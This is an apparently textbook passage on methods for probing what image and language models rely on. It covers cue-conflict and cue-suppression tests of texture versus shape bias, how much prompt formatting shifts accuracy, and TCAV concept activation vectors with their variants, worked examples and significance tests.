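Researchers mostly use the transformations described so far to test whether a model is robust to irrelevant changes in its input. They have also used transformations to find out which cue a model relies on, and the longest-running debate is over texture versus shape.

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested networks and people on images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. They made these images with style transfer, which repaints one picture in the surface pattern of another. A standard ResNet-50 gave a picture of a cat with elephant skin a 63.9% probability of being an Indian elephant, and "cat" was not among its top three answers. People mostly classified such images by shape. The researchers concluded that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet are strongly biased towards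 texture. The bias isn't inevitable, because the same architecture learned to use shape when they trained it on repainted photographs.

The full test has 1,280 conflicting images from 16 broad classes. Its score is the share of shape answers among the answers that match one of the two cues:

shape bias = n(shape) / [ n(shape) + n(texture) ]

Researchers still use this formula, for instance in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025).

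The formula for shape bias leaves out every image for which the model's answer matches neither cue. In an example from *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a model that identifies the shape in 8% of the images and the texture in 2% gets the same shape bias as one that identifies the shape in 80% and the texture in 20%. The score can also rise when a model gets worse at identifying texture but no better at identifying shape.

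Restricting the permitted answers also changes the measured shape bias. If a model's first choice is "rabbit" but only "cat" and "dog" are allowed, the test records whichever of those two it ranks higher. For a set of convolutional networks, Kim, Lee and colleagues found that the answer matched the shape in 4% of the conflicting images and the texture in 21% when all labels were available. With restricted labels, the figures were 20% and 30%. Putting these averages into the formula gives a shape bias of 16% with all labels and 40% with restricted labels, for the same networks and images.

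Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object to the images. The repainting transfers colour and fragments of outline along with the texture. It also covers the background, so the texture cue takes up more of the picture than the shape cue. The human participants in the original study answered by clicking on icons of each object's silhouette, which may have nudged them towards shape.

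Burgert and colleagues removed one cue at a time instead. They took 800 photographs from 16 classes and made four altered versions of each:

- To disrupt global shape, they cut the picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces.
- To disrupt local shape, they did the same with a 6 × 6 grid.
- To reduce texture, they used a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly preserves edges.
- To remove colour, they converted the picture to grey.

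Twenty people and twelve networks classified the pictures. The table gives accuracy on the altered pictures as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
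| ConvNeXtV2 | 95 | 65 | 93 | 97 |
| Vision transformer | 93 | 64 | 92 | 98 |
| CLIP vision transformer | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |

The standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy after smoothing, which should have hurt it badly if it depended mainly on texture. Shuffling small pieces of the image left it with 28%. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely on local shape, and that modern training reduces this reliance. When they trained ResNet-50 on other kinds of pictures, it responded most to colour in most of the medical datasets and was more sensitive to texture on aerial photographs than on everyday ones. These differences are hard to reconcile with a fixed preference built into the architecture.

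### Why the designs disagree

A conflict test measures which cue determines the model's prediction when two cues point to different classes, while a suppression test measures whether the remaining evidence is enough when one cue is removed. The two tests can give different results even for the same network and picture.

In an invented example, a network adds up evidence for each class. A normal photograph of a cat gets 6 points for texture and 5 for shape, and "cat" wins if it gets at least 7.5 points. If elephant skin, also worth 6 points, replaces the cat's fur, the elephant beats the cat by 6 to 5, and the conflict test records a preference for texture. In the suppression test, smoothing removes half of the texture evidence and shuffling removes four fifths of the shape evidence. The smoothed image gets 3 + 5 = 8 points for "cat" and is still classified as a cat, while the shuffled image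 gets 6 + 1 = 7 and is not. The suppression test therefore indicates that the network relies on shape.

The unequal doses in this example are close to the real ones. Burgert and colleagues found, using standard image measurements, that the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture signal, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape signal. A fair comparison would need equal doses, but texture and shape have no common unit. The finding that smoothing does little damage is therefore well supported for that amount of smoothing, but the ranking of shape above texture is less certain.

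The two studies' findings are also closer than their titles suggest. The standard ResNet-50 kept 83% of its accuracy when the global arrangement was scrambled, so it doesn't need the whole outline of an object. Geirhos and colleagues had claimed roughly the same. The remaining dispute is whether to call the small details it uses "texture" or "local shape". An eye or a paw is a shape, but a patch of elephant skin also consists of small edges.

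Kim, Lee and colleagues think that Burgert and colleagues still don't fully account for low-level texture. Their own benchmark tests shape and texture with separate pictures instead of hybrids, and scores each cue by how high the correct label ranks among all of the model's labels. But the shape pictures come from classes such as clocks, and the texture pictures from classes such as strawberries, so a comparison of the two scores also depends on the choice of classes.

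### Side effects and averages

Almost every transformation changes more than the property it targets. Blurring a photo of a zebra weakens its stripes, but also its whiskers, its outline and the grass. In measurements by Burgert and colleagues, ordinary blur reduced the texture signal to 35% and the shape signal to 66%. Rotating an image leaves empty corners and requires interpolating pixel values. ImageNet-C stores its images as compressed files, so its noisy photographs also have slight compression damage.

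A drop in accuracy doesn't show which cue the model lost. Shuffling pieces of a photograph breaks up the outline, but it also creates a grid of false edges that no training photograph contained, and the model may be responding to those edges (the extrapolation problem from the previous section). Modern training recipes also often cut out or mix parts of the training pictures, so the modern ResNet-50's better result on shuffled pictures may partly reflect training on altered pictures. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

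An analyst can check a result by repeating the test with a transformation that targets the same cue but has different side effects. Burgert and colleagues also rotated the pieces of each picture in place, and most of the results stayed similar. The exceptions were two medical datasets, where models were less affected by rotating the pieces than by shuffling them, so their measured sensitivity to shape depends on how the analyst disrupts the shape.

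Averages can also hide groups of inputs that behave differently. If a blur lowers accuracy by 40 percentage points on 10% of photographs, perhaps those taken at night, and has no effect on the rest, overall accuracy drops by only 4 points. Burgert and colleagues looked at each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes separately. Disrupting local shape did more harm than reducing texture for 88% of them, but not for the other 120 or so. The classes with unusually low reliance on local shape included corn, stone walls and zebras. The zebra result is consistent with the network recognizing zebras by their stripes, but shuffling pieces of a photograph also preserves the colours and the grass, which the network could be using instead.

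### Reformatting a prompt

Language models offer a similar test. An analyst can change the layout of a prompt without changing its meaning, for instance by writing "ANSWER" for "Answer" or replacing a colon with a dash. (Changing the meaning of a text is a separate problem.) Layouts have no natural order from weak to strong, so there is no response curve. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, instead report the spread:

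spread = highest accuracy over the formats − lowest accuracy over the formats

"Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design" compares a model's accuracy across equivalent prompt formats. It uses a set of rules to generate formats that differ in capitalization, spacing, separators and the numbering of options. Several models, including versions of LLaMA-2, were tested on 53 classification tasks with ten random formats per task, while the questions and solved examples in the prompt stayed the same. The median spread in accuracy between the best and worst formats was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest was 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B. The effect remained with larger models, more examples and training to follow instructions. Because adding formats can widen the spread but never narrow it, spreads from studies with different numbers of formats are not comparable.

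The format could also change which model scored higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points in one format, the other led by at least 2 points in a different format 14% of the time. Formats that worked well for one model often didn't work well for another, so testing every model in the same format doesn't make the comparison fair.

More recent work has found the same sensitivity. In *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025), changing only the character that separates the solved examples moved accuracy by up to 30 points. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews a study of 20 models and 39 tasks in which rewording the instructions changed both the models' scores and their ranking. Rewording is a less exact transformation than reformatting, because a paraphrase may be slightly clearer or vaguer than the original. *Prompt Design at Scale*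 (2026) cites a comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in which the more capable model was less sensitive to format but still affected by it. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) reports that, in two families of models, the smaller models responded more to changes in the second half of the prompt and the larger ones to changes in the first half.

Part of the effect comes from scoring, because a program usually has to find the model's answer in its text and counts an answer it can't find as wrong. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) covers 140,000 responses from four models on seven tasks, using five prompt layouts. The prompts were padded to the same number of characters to keep length from affecting the results. Differences in accuracy between layouts were closely tied to whether the scoring program could read the answers. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026)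 describes two such failures on mathematics questions, where the models had to put the final answer in a marked box. Some responses had no box, and others copied the placeholder from the instructions. Of six wordings tested on six models, one gave the best accuracy for four of the models, while Qwen3-32B did better with another.

Unreadable answers can't explain all of the spread, however. For their main results, Sclar and colleagues checked whether the model gave the correct option a higher probability than the other valid options, which always produces a readable answer. This method gave the median spread of 7.5 points. The spreads were even larger when they compared the text of the responses with the correct answers.

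## Concept activation vectors and the TCAV score

An analyst can collect pictures that show a concept, such as stripes or women, even though no fixed rule makes a photograph more striped or the person in it more female. Kim and colleagues use such pictures to find a direction in a network's activations that represents the concept, then measure how a class logit changes along it. They call the direction a concept activation vector (CAV) and the method TCAV, short for "testing with CAVs".

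### From example pictures to a score

To test whether a "zebra" logit depends on stripes, the analyst works through six steps:

1. Collect pictures of striped things, and a negative set of pictures without the concept, often random photographs.
2. Run the network on both sets and record the activations at one chosen layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart.
4. Take the classifier's weights, which form an arrow perpendicular to its boundary, and scale the arrow to length 1. This is the CAV, and it points towards the striped pictures.
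5. For each zebra photograph, compute the gradient of the "zebra" logit with respect to the layer's activations, and take its dot product with the CAV.
6. Report the share of zebra photographs for which the result is above zero.

The network needs no retraining, and "striped" doesn't have to be one of its classes or appear as a label in its training data.

Write a for the activations that input x produces at the chosen layer, h for the rest of the network from that layer to the class logit, and v for the CAV. The conceptual sensitivity of the input is

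S(x) = lim (ε→0) [ h(a + εv) − h(a) ] / ε = ∇h(a) · v

This is the small-step derivative from the first section, taken in a hidden layer instead of at the pixels. The TCAV score turns the sensitivities into one number for the class:

TCAV score = (number of class inputs with S(x) > 0) / (number of class inputs)

Suppose that a layer has only two activations and that the classifier's weights are (4, 3). Their length is 5, so the CAV is (0.8, 0.6). Four inputs then give these results:

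| Input | Gradient of the logit | Products with the CAV | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0.5) | 0.80 + 0.30 | 1.10 |
| 2 | (0.5, −0.2) | 0.40 − 0.12 | 0.28 |
| 3 | (−0.3, 0.2) | −0.24 + 0.12 | −0.12 |
| 4 | (0.1, −0.1) | 0.08 − 0.06 | 0.02 |

Three of the four sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. The fourth sensitivity is close to zero, yet it counts as much as the first. If the third sensitivity were −12 instead of −0.12, the average would fall from 0.32 to −2.65, but the score would still be 0.75.

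*Performing Global Model Analysis with TCAV*, a tutorial from Google's PAIR research group, applies the method to a language model that classifies sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The concept examples were 28 sentences that mention acting, actors or actresses, and the score for the positive class was about 0.91. This means that the sensitivity was positive for about 91% of the inputs. PAIR calls this a strong positive effect, but the score could be this high even if mentions of acting barely changed any of the predictions.

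### Why not average the sizes?

Kim and colleagues mention that one could use a measure that accounts for the size of each sensitivity. However, that size depends on the scale on which the layer happens to store the concept.

*Concept Gradient* (Bai, Ravikumar and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a model's output is 0.1 times one concept plus 1 times another, so the second matters ten times as much. A hidden layer stores the first concept divided by 100 and the second one unchanged, and the later layers multiply the first activation by 10. The conceptual sensitivities at that layer are therefore 10 for the first concept and 1 for the second, so their signs are right but they rank the concepts in the wrong order.

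The cause is that one step along the first CAV changes the first concept by 100 units, while one step along the second changes the second concept by only 1. Bai and colleagues correct for this by dividing by the rate at which the concept itself changes. If g(a) is a function that predicts the amount of the concept from the activations, their concept gradient is

CG(x) = ∇g(a) · ∇h(a) / ‖∇g(a)‖²

In the example this gives the correct values, 0.1 and 1. The function g can also be a neural network, so the concept's direction can vary between inputs. They obtain g by training a copy of the original model to predict the concept. On real data, though, the choice of scaling made little difference to their results, probably because trained networks rarely store concepts on such unequal scales.

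Counting signs can exaggerate a small sensitivity. In many networks the logit is a weighted sum of the activations in the last hidden layer. The gradient at that layer is the list of weights, which is the same for every input, so every input has the same conceptual sensitivity. Any CAV at that layer will then score either 0 or 1, even if the sensitivity is only 0.001.

In *Best of both worlds*, Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021) found extreme scores for a concept that was irrelevant to the task. They trained a small network to tell vertical bars from horizontal ones. The bars were red or green, but colour was unrelated to orientation, and the network classified every test picture correctly. The activations still encoded colour, so the researchers could train a colour CAV. Its sensitivities were small but mostly had the same sign within a layer, positive in the first two layers and negative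 in the third. In two of the three layers, the score passed TCAV's significance test, which compares a concept's scores with those of random directions. Retraining the CAV on resampled pictures could flip an irrelevant concept's score from 0 to 1. PAIR recommends using the layer closest to the prediction, where the gradient usually varies least between inputs.

### Relative CAVs

The negative set affects the CAV as much as the concept examples do. If most of the striped pictures are close-ups of fabric and the negative set is ordinary photographs, the classifier can separate them by detecting fabric rather than stripes. PAIR suggests using plain T-shirts as the negative set when the striped pictures all show T-shirts.

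Kim and colleagues generalize CAVs to relative CAVs, which they train on two sets of concept examples instead of one set and random pictures. For "striped", the negative set might contain dotted and meshed textures. Because all of these pictures show regular patterns, a classifier can't separate them by the presence of a pattern, so the direction it finds is more specific to stripes.

The score then measures the effect of stripes relative to dots. If a step towards stripes raises the "zebra" logit by 3 and a step towards dots raises it by 1, moving from dots towards stripes raises the logit, so the relative sensitivity is positive. It is also positive if stripes lower the logit by 1 and dots lower it by 3. A high relative score therefore shows that stripes lead to a higher "zebra" logit than dots do, but not that stripes raise the logit. Swapping the two sets reverses the vector's direction,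 so a score of 0.8 for stripes over dots becomes 0.2 for dots over stripes (if no sensitivity is exactly zero).

In the film review example, PAIR took the sentences that contained "actor", made copies with "actress" in its place, and trained a relative CAV on the two sets. Each copy differed from its original by one word, so the CAV couldn't reflect differences in topic or in how favourable the reviews were. The result was not statistically significant, so the test gave no evidence that the classifier treats the two words differently.

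An analyst can also inspect a CAV by using it to sort other pictures. Kim and colleagues trained a CAV on pictures of chief executives, then ranked pictures of stripes by the cosine similarity between their activations and the CAV. The top three were pinstripes, presumably because the CAV also encoded the suits and ties the executives wore.

### Zebras, aprons and dumbbells

Kim and colleagues tested two widely used image classifiers, GoogLeNet and Inception V3, on concepts that were not among their classes. Stripes were important for "zebra", red for "fire engine" and Siberian huskies for "dogsled". "Dotted" also had a high score for zebras at one layer of GoogLeNet, but it failed the significance test. "Striped" was the most important concept for zebras wherever the CAVs passed the test.

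They also found that the concept "female" was highly relevant to "apron", and that one racial group was relevant to "ping-pong ball", although nobody had trained the networks to recognize gender or race. The apron result means that, for photographs labelled "apron", moving the activations in a direction learned from pictures of women tends to raise the "apron" logit. This is probably because women wore many of the aprons in the training photographs. But the direction may also include hair or clothing common in the pictures of women, so the score alone doesn't show that gender itself affects the logit.

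In a TCAV test with only 30 pictures per concept, "arms" was more important for "dumbbell" than the other concepts tested. Earlier researchers had generated pictures to strongly activate a network's dumbbell unit, and these showed a dumbbell with an arm attached. That agreement is useful because the two methods work very differently. The result also suggests that a few dozen examples can be enough for a simple concept. PAIR gives 15 as a rough minimum.

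The results depended on the layer. Linear classifiers could detect colours from activations throughout the network, but they detected objects and people more accurately in later layers. Textures affected the "zebra" logit even at early layers, while the effect of race on "ping-pong ball" grew towards the output. A claim such as "stripes matter for zebras" should therefore include the layer where the effect was measured.

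Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, adapted the method to a vision transformer. They compute a sensitivity for each patch of the picture, weight it by how much attention the model's summary of the picture pays to that patch, and average the results:

S(x) = (1/N) Σᵢ wᵢ [ ∇ᵢh · v ]

Here N is the number of patches, wᵢ is the attention weight of patch i, and ∇ᵢh is that patch's part of the gradient. The score is again the share of inputs with a positive result. Relative CAVs were trained on 120 pictures per concept, and the training was repeated 50 times with different negative sets. The test used 200 photographs per class. In the deeper layers, the concept people would expect usually scored highest.

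The results for dogsleds were less clear. In one photograph, the patches showing huskies had mostly negative sensitivities, and the husky concept had lower scores for the dogsled class. Eggen and colleagues suggest that the CAV may have captured something else that appeared with the huskies in the example pictures, or that huskies may not be enough to identify a dogsled. The transformer could also differ from the networks that Kim and colleagues tested. Nobody can tell which explanation is right without knowing what the model relies on.

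### Pictures with captions

Most of the results above match what people already believed, so they are weak evidence that the method works. Kim and colleagues also tested it on the captioned photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers from their heatmap study, where they knew roughly what each network used. They trained four networks on these photographs, one with captions that were always correct and the others with some captions replaced by random words, which made the picture more useful for those networks.

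The researchers again used accuracy on photographs without captions to measure how much a network relied on the picture. They then trained one CAV for the picture and one for the caption. For the caption CAV, they kept the caption and shuffled all the other pixels so that nothing else was recognizable.

The TCAV scores closely followed the accuracies. All four networks recognized cabs mainly from the picture, and the picture concept scored high in each. For cucumbers, the networks trained with less reliable captions were more accurate without captions, and the picture concept scored higher in those networks.

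This was a better test than the zebras, but it covered only four networks and reported the comparison for two classes. The ground truth was also approximate. Accuracy without captions shows whether the picture is sufficient on its own, and a network might manage without the caption but still follow it when there is one. (The texture and shape experiments ran into the same difference between removing a cue and setting two cues against each other.)

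The heatmap study, in which people identified the more important cue only 52% of the time, used two of these four networks. Each participant did six tasks. In each task, they saw four photographs with their heatmaps, then rated the picture and the caption on a ten-point scale. In more than half of the conditions, they either saw no significant difference between the two cues or rated the wrong one higher. Whenever one of the two kinds of heatmap conveyed the right answer, the other did not. The participants never saw TCAV scores, so the study doesn't show that they would have interpreted those any better.

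### Where the scores and the doctors disagreed

Kim and colleagues also tested a model that grades diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can damage sight, from photographs of the retina. The grades run from 0 (no disease) to 4 (most severe). Doctors base the grade on signs such as tiny aneurysms and scars from laser treatment. Kim and colleagues trained a CAV for each of several signs.

At level 4, the scores were high for signs that doctors associate with that level and low for a sign they don't use. At level 1, the scores sometimes diverged from the doctors' criteria. One type of aneurysm scored fairly high, although it is more common at level 2. The model also often graded level 1 cases as level 2. The doctor who reviewed the results said she would like to tell the model to give this type of aneurysm less importance at level 1.

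The score doesn't fully explain the error, though. A high score at level 1 means that the sign tends to raise the level 1 logit. The sign would push the model towards level 2 only if it raised the level 2 logit by more, and the score can't show this because it counts how often the sign raises a logit, not by how much. Still, the score gave the doctor a specific suspicion to follow up, which a heatmap of the same photograph might not have done.

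### Concepts and outputs on a scale

Many medical concepts vary by degree. Cell nuclei, for example, can be slightly or greatly enlarged, and dividing them into "large" and "not large" loses information. Graziani, Andrearczyk and Müller (2018), in *Regression Concept Vectors for Bidirectional Explanations in Histopathology*, replace the linear classifier with linear regression, which predicts a measurement from the activations. The resulting vector points towards the activations for larger measurements, and the rest of the method stays the same.

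They tested a network that detects tumours in small pieces of breast tissue images. Using 300 pieces with outlined nuclei, they found directions for the size, shape and texture of the nuclei, and they measured the sensitivities on 300 other pieces. They also proposed a score that doesn't depend only on signs:

Br = R² × (mean of the sensitivities / standard deviation of the sensitivities)

R² measures how well the regression fits, with 1 for a perfect fit. The Br scores for all concepts are divided by the largest absolute value among them, so they lie between −1 and 1. Contrast within nuclei had a TCAV score of 0.75 and a Br of 0.25. A texture measure called correlation had a TCAV score of 0.1 and a Br of −1, so it counted most strongly against "tumour". The regression couldn't reliably predict one shape measure, which passed the significance test for TCAV but had a Br close to zero.

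Graziani and colleagues' Br score measures how consistent the sensitivities are, with a penalty for concepts that the layer encodes badly. It still doesn't measure the size of an effect, because multiplying all the sensitivities by 100 multiplies both their mean and their standard deviation by 100, and the ratio stays the same.

The model's output can also be continuous. In *Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors*, Labroo, Qian and Knill (2026) tested two systems that grade language learners' spoken English from 0 to 6. Employers and immigration authorities rely on such grades, so a speaker's gender or first language should not affect the grades. One system uses the language model BERT and receives only a transcript, while the other uses the speech recognition model Whisper and also receives the recording.

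There is no class to count over, so they compare the CAV with the gradient of the predicted grade for every speaker and average the result:

B = E[ 1 − cos(v, ∇h(a)) ]

A value of 1 means that the concept direction is perpendicular to the direction that raises the grade, so a small step along the concept direction doesn't change the grade. Values below 1 mean that more of the concept tends to raise the grade, and values above 1 mean that it tends to lower the grade. The table gives results for 1,657 speakers. The second column is the difference in average human grade between speakers with and without the attribute. A2, an elementary level on the European scale of language ability, serves as a check because the grade should depend on ability.

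| Concept | Difference in human grade | BERT, layer 1 | BERT, layer 2 | Whisper, first layer tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2 or higher | +2.51 | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0.83 |
| Dutch speaker | +0.82 | 0.91 | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Gujarati speaker | −0.45 | 1.03 | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| Female | 0.00 | 0.99 | 1.11 | 1.02 |

The Whisper system encoded the speaker's gender but hardly used it. A linear classifier could identify gender from its activations with 85% accuracy, compared with 57% and 52% for the two BERT layers. But the system's predicted grade barely responded to the gender direction, so an auditor who checked only whether gender was encoded would have suspected the wrong system.

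The BERT system responded strongly to the Dutch direction, but this isn't necessarily bias. Dutch speakers in the data spoke better English on average, so the CAV may point partly towards ability. Labroo and colleagues therefore interpreted each value alongside the difference in human grades.

They also conclude that the BERT system becomes more sensitive to ability in its later layer. This is hard to establish with this measure because the first layer has 600 activations and the second has 20. Two random directions in a 20-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 0.22, positive or negative, compared with 0.04 in 600 dimensions and 0.02 in the 2,048 dimensions of the Whisper layer, so larger departures from 1 are expected in the smaller layer. By this standard, the value of 1.11 for female speakers is unremarkable. The cosine also ignores the length of the gradient, so B doesn't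 show how many points a speaker would gain or lose.

The researchers also looked for concept directions among the patterns of a sparse autoencoder. This made the concepts easier to read but reduced the measured sensitivities. For Dutch speakers at the second BERT layer, B rose from 0.52 to 0.92. The researchers concluded that the autoencoder didn't improve the measurement of bias.

Other audits apply the method to sound without any grading. *Beyond Genre* (2025) reports using CAVs to test whether a singer's gender and language influence how four music models represent genre. The CAV training sets were balanced to keep genre differences out of the concept directions. The biases varied from model to model.

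### What a gradient leaves out

Conceptual sensitivity is a slope, so it doesn't measure how much the concept contributed to the output. The two differ when the output is saturated, as with the "zebra" logit in the first section, which levels off once there are plenty of stripes. Suppose this logit equals the stripe level up to 3 and then stays at 3. A photograph with a stripe level of 5 has a sensitivity of zero, although the stripes contributed 3 to its logit.

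The TCAV score counts only sensitivities above zero. If every zebra photograph were saturated like this one, the score for stripes would be 0, the same as if stripes lowered the model's output for "zebra" in every photograph.

Conversely, a photograph with no stripes has a sensitivity of 1 under this rule because adding stripes would raise the logit, even though stripes contributed nothing to its current value. Schrouff and colleagues note that the gradient can align strongly with the CAV whether the prediction would rise from 0.9 to 0.92 or from 0.1 to 0.9. Using logits instead of probabilities doesn't fully solve the problem, because units inside the network can also saturate.

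### Integrated conceptual sensitivity

Schrouff and colleagues replaced the slope at one point with an average over a path. They combined TCAV with integrated gradients, a method for producing heatmaps that adds up the gradients between an uninformative input, called the baseline, and the actual input. With a for the input's activations and a′ for the baseline's, integrated conceptual sensitivity (ICS) is

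ICS(x) = [ (a − a′) · v ] × ∫₀¹ ∇h(a′ + α(a − a′)) · v dα

The first factor is the distance between the baseline and the input along the CAV. The second is the average conceptual sensitivity along the straight line between them, with α running from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the stripes example, with a baseline of no stripes, the distance is 5. The slope is 1 for the first three units and 0 for the last two, so the average is 0.6. The ICS is 5 × 0.6 = 3, which is the amount the stripes contributed. For the photograph without stripes, the distance and the ICS are both 0.

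The baseline can be a black or white picture, or activations for which the model is completely undecided. It can also be the input's own activations with some of the concept taken away, a′ = a − λv, where λ sets the amount. The path then runs along the CAV itself, and the integral reduces to a difference:

ICS(x) = h(a) − h(a − λv)

This is a large-step test, and it requires only two runs of the later layers. But the analyst has to choose λ. For the photograph with a stripe level of 5, λ = 5 gives an ICS of 3, while λ = 1 gives 0 because the logit is still saturated at 4. One option is to remove just enough of the concept to reach the linear classifier's boundary. A large step may also produce activations that no real picture would, like the 20-year-old drivers with 40 years of experience.

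For a global explanation, Schrouff and colleagues average the ICS over the class, so the result reflects the size of each effect. In the experiment with coloured bars, the ICS for orientation was close to plus or minus 50 percentage points and the ICS for colour was close to zero, as it should be. However, the method needed many examples. When they cut the number of training pictures per activation from 30 to 0.1, the gap between scores for relevant and irrelevant concepts shrank from 45 to 15 percentage points. Adding flipped and recoloured copies of the concept pictures helped in larger networks.

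The two scores can lead to different conclusions about bias. For the class "basketball" in another image classifier, the ball, hoop, floor and jersey all had TCAV scores of 1, while gender had 0.85 and race 0.91. The ICS ranked the ball first and the hoop second, and its values for gender and race were no different from those of CAVs trained on shuffled labels. Schrouff and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove the model is unbiased. The ICS uses the same CAVs as the TCAV score, so an error in the direction for race would make both results wrong.

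They also asked 78 machine-learning researchers and practitioners to predict whether a classifier would label each of 40 pictures "zebra". Participants were right 69% of the time without explanations, 65% with the global scores for the class, and 82% when they also saw the ICS scores for each picture. The global scores had little chance to help because they summarize ordinary zebras, and many of the pictures were unusual, such as a cross between a zebra and a donkey. The ICS scores could help participants predict the label without understanding the model. These scores reflect the change in the model's own output, so scores near zero for every concept could suggest that the answer was "not zebra". Some participants wondered whether they could rely on this.

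## How much the concept score varies between runs

In a layer with thousands of activations, a linear classifier can separate almost any two small sets of pictures, including two random ones. An analyst who labels one random set "striped" still gets a CAV, a sensitivity for every zebra photograph and a TCAV score. At the last hidden layer, the score for any CAV, including this one, is often exactly 0 or 1. Before interpreting a score, the analyst needs to know what scores meaningless directions get and how much the score would change with different pictures.

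### Testing against random pictures

Kim and colleagues guard against meaningless CAVs by repeating the procedure, typically 500 times, with a new batch of random pictures as the negative set each time. A two-sided t-test then checks whether the average score differs from 0.5, the value they expect from a concept unrelated to the class:

t = (mean score − 0.5) / (standard deviation of the scores / √number of runs)

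If t is far from zero in either direction, the analyst rejects the null hypothesis that the true average is 0.5. Kim and colleagues reported only CAVs that passed this test. They also applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, in their case two. A larger audit needs a larger divisor. Ten concepts at five layers make 50 tests, and with a threshold of 0.05 an analyst should expect two or three false alarms even if none of the concepts matters. Halving the threshold still leaves about one.

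*Explaining Explainability* (2024) describes a version of the test that replaces the fixed value of 0.5 with the scores of random CAVs, each trained on two random sets. It compares the mean of these scores with the mean of the concept's scores using Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to have different spreads. The random mean is often very close to 0.5 because, as with relative CAVs, swapping the two sets reverses the direction, so high and low scores are equally likely.

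A significant result shows that the direction tends to push the logit the same way across runs, but not that the push is large. If the scores average 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.1, then t is 0.9 after 20 runs and 4.5 after 500, so adding runs can make a trivial deviation significant. A significant result also doesn't show that the concept is the cause, because CAVs that partly reflect fabric instead of stripes can score just as consistently. A failed test doesn't rule out an effect, because positive and negative sensitivities can balance out to a score of 0.5.

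### Five hundred runs on the same concept pictures

The t-test treats the runs as independent, but *Explaining Explainability* notes that the usual procedure changes only the random pictures between runs. If the concept pictures happen to be unusual, all 500 CAVs have the same error.

The size of this error is easy to calculate for the simplest kind of CAV, the average activations of the concept pictures minus those of the non-concept pictures. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, give its covariance, which describes how much the vector varies when the analyst draws new pictures:

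Cov(CAV) = Σ₁/n₁ + Σ₂/n₂

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of non-concept and concept pictures, and Σ₁ and Σ₂ are the covariances of their activations. Adding non-concept pictures shrinks only the first term. Suppose an activation has a variance of 1 in both groups and each run uses 50 pictures of each kind. The corresponding CAV entry then has a variance of 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.04. Averaging 500 independent runs would reduce this to 0.00008. If every run uses the same concept pictures, the variance falls only to about 0.02, 250 times as large.

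A random set of 50 pictures could pass the test if the analyst called it a concept and kept it for all 500 runs. By chance, its average activations differ slightly from those of the other random pictures, and every CAV points partly in the direction of that difference.

*Robust Semantic Interpretability* (2021) reports that the t-test had a false positive rate of 100% on the concepts considered. The paper gives a different explanation: the directions produced by chance don't follow a normal distribution, and the t-test underestimates their variance. It proposes a permutation test instead, in which the analyst shuffles the labels "concept" and "non-concept" among the pictures, trains a direction on the shuffled labels, and repeats this 500 times. The real concept's result must be more extreme than nearly all of the shuffled results. Each shuffle also changes which pictures make up the "concept"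 set, so the comparison includes the error that the usual runs share. The false positive rate fell to 0%, but a test that rarely found any concept significant could also have a rate of 0%.

Madsen, Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues (2023), in *Concept-Based Explainability for an EEG Transformer Model*, also found that TCAV scores were clearly not normally distributed. They replaced the t-test with the Mann-Whitney test, which compares ranks, and used 50 random sets. Their model classifies recordings of the brain's electrical activity. For the class "left fist movement", activity in the motor area of the right hemisphere scored significantly above 0.5 at all five layers, while the result for the primary visual cortex was never significant. The motor result fits the anatomy, since the right side of the brain controls the left hand. But the Mann-Whitney test also assumes independent runs, so it doesn't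 solve the problem of shared concept pictures.

A more direct solution is to redraw both sets. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (2026), an audit of models that detect skin cancer, redrew both in each of its 20 runs per concept. Some overlap remains, because two sets of 100 pictures from a pool of 452 share about 22 on average. The audit's random scores came from comparing one fixed random set with others, so those runs also shared pictures. The audit reports a p-value and the size of the effect, calculated as the concept's mean score minus the random mean.

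### More pictures steady the direction, but not always the score

In the four-input example from the previous section, the CAV was (0.8, 0.6) and the score was 0.75. If the analyst repeats the run with different random pictures, the new CAV might be (0.6, 0.8), which points 16 degrees away from the first.

| Input | Sensitivity with CAV (0.8, 0.6) | Sensitivity with CAV (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
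| 1 | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| 3 | −0.12 | −0.02 |
| 4 | 0.02 | −0.02 |

The score drops to 0.50 because the fourth sensitivity changed sign, although it moved by only 0.04.

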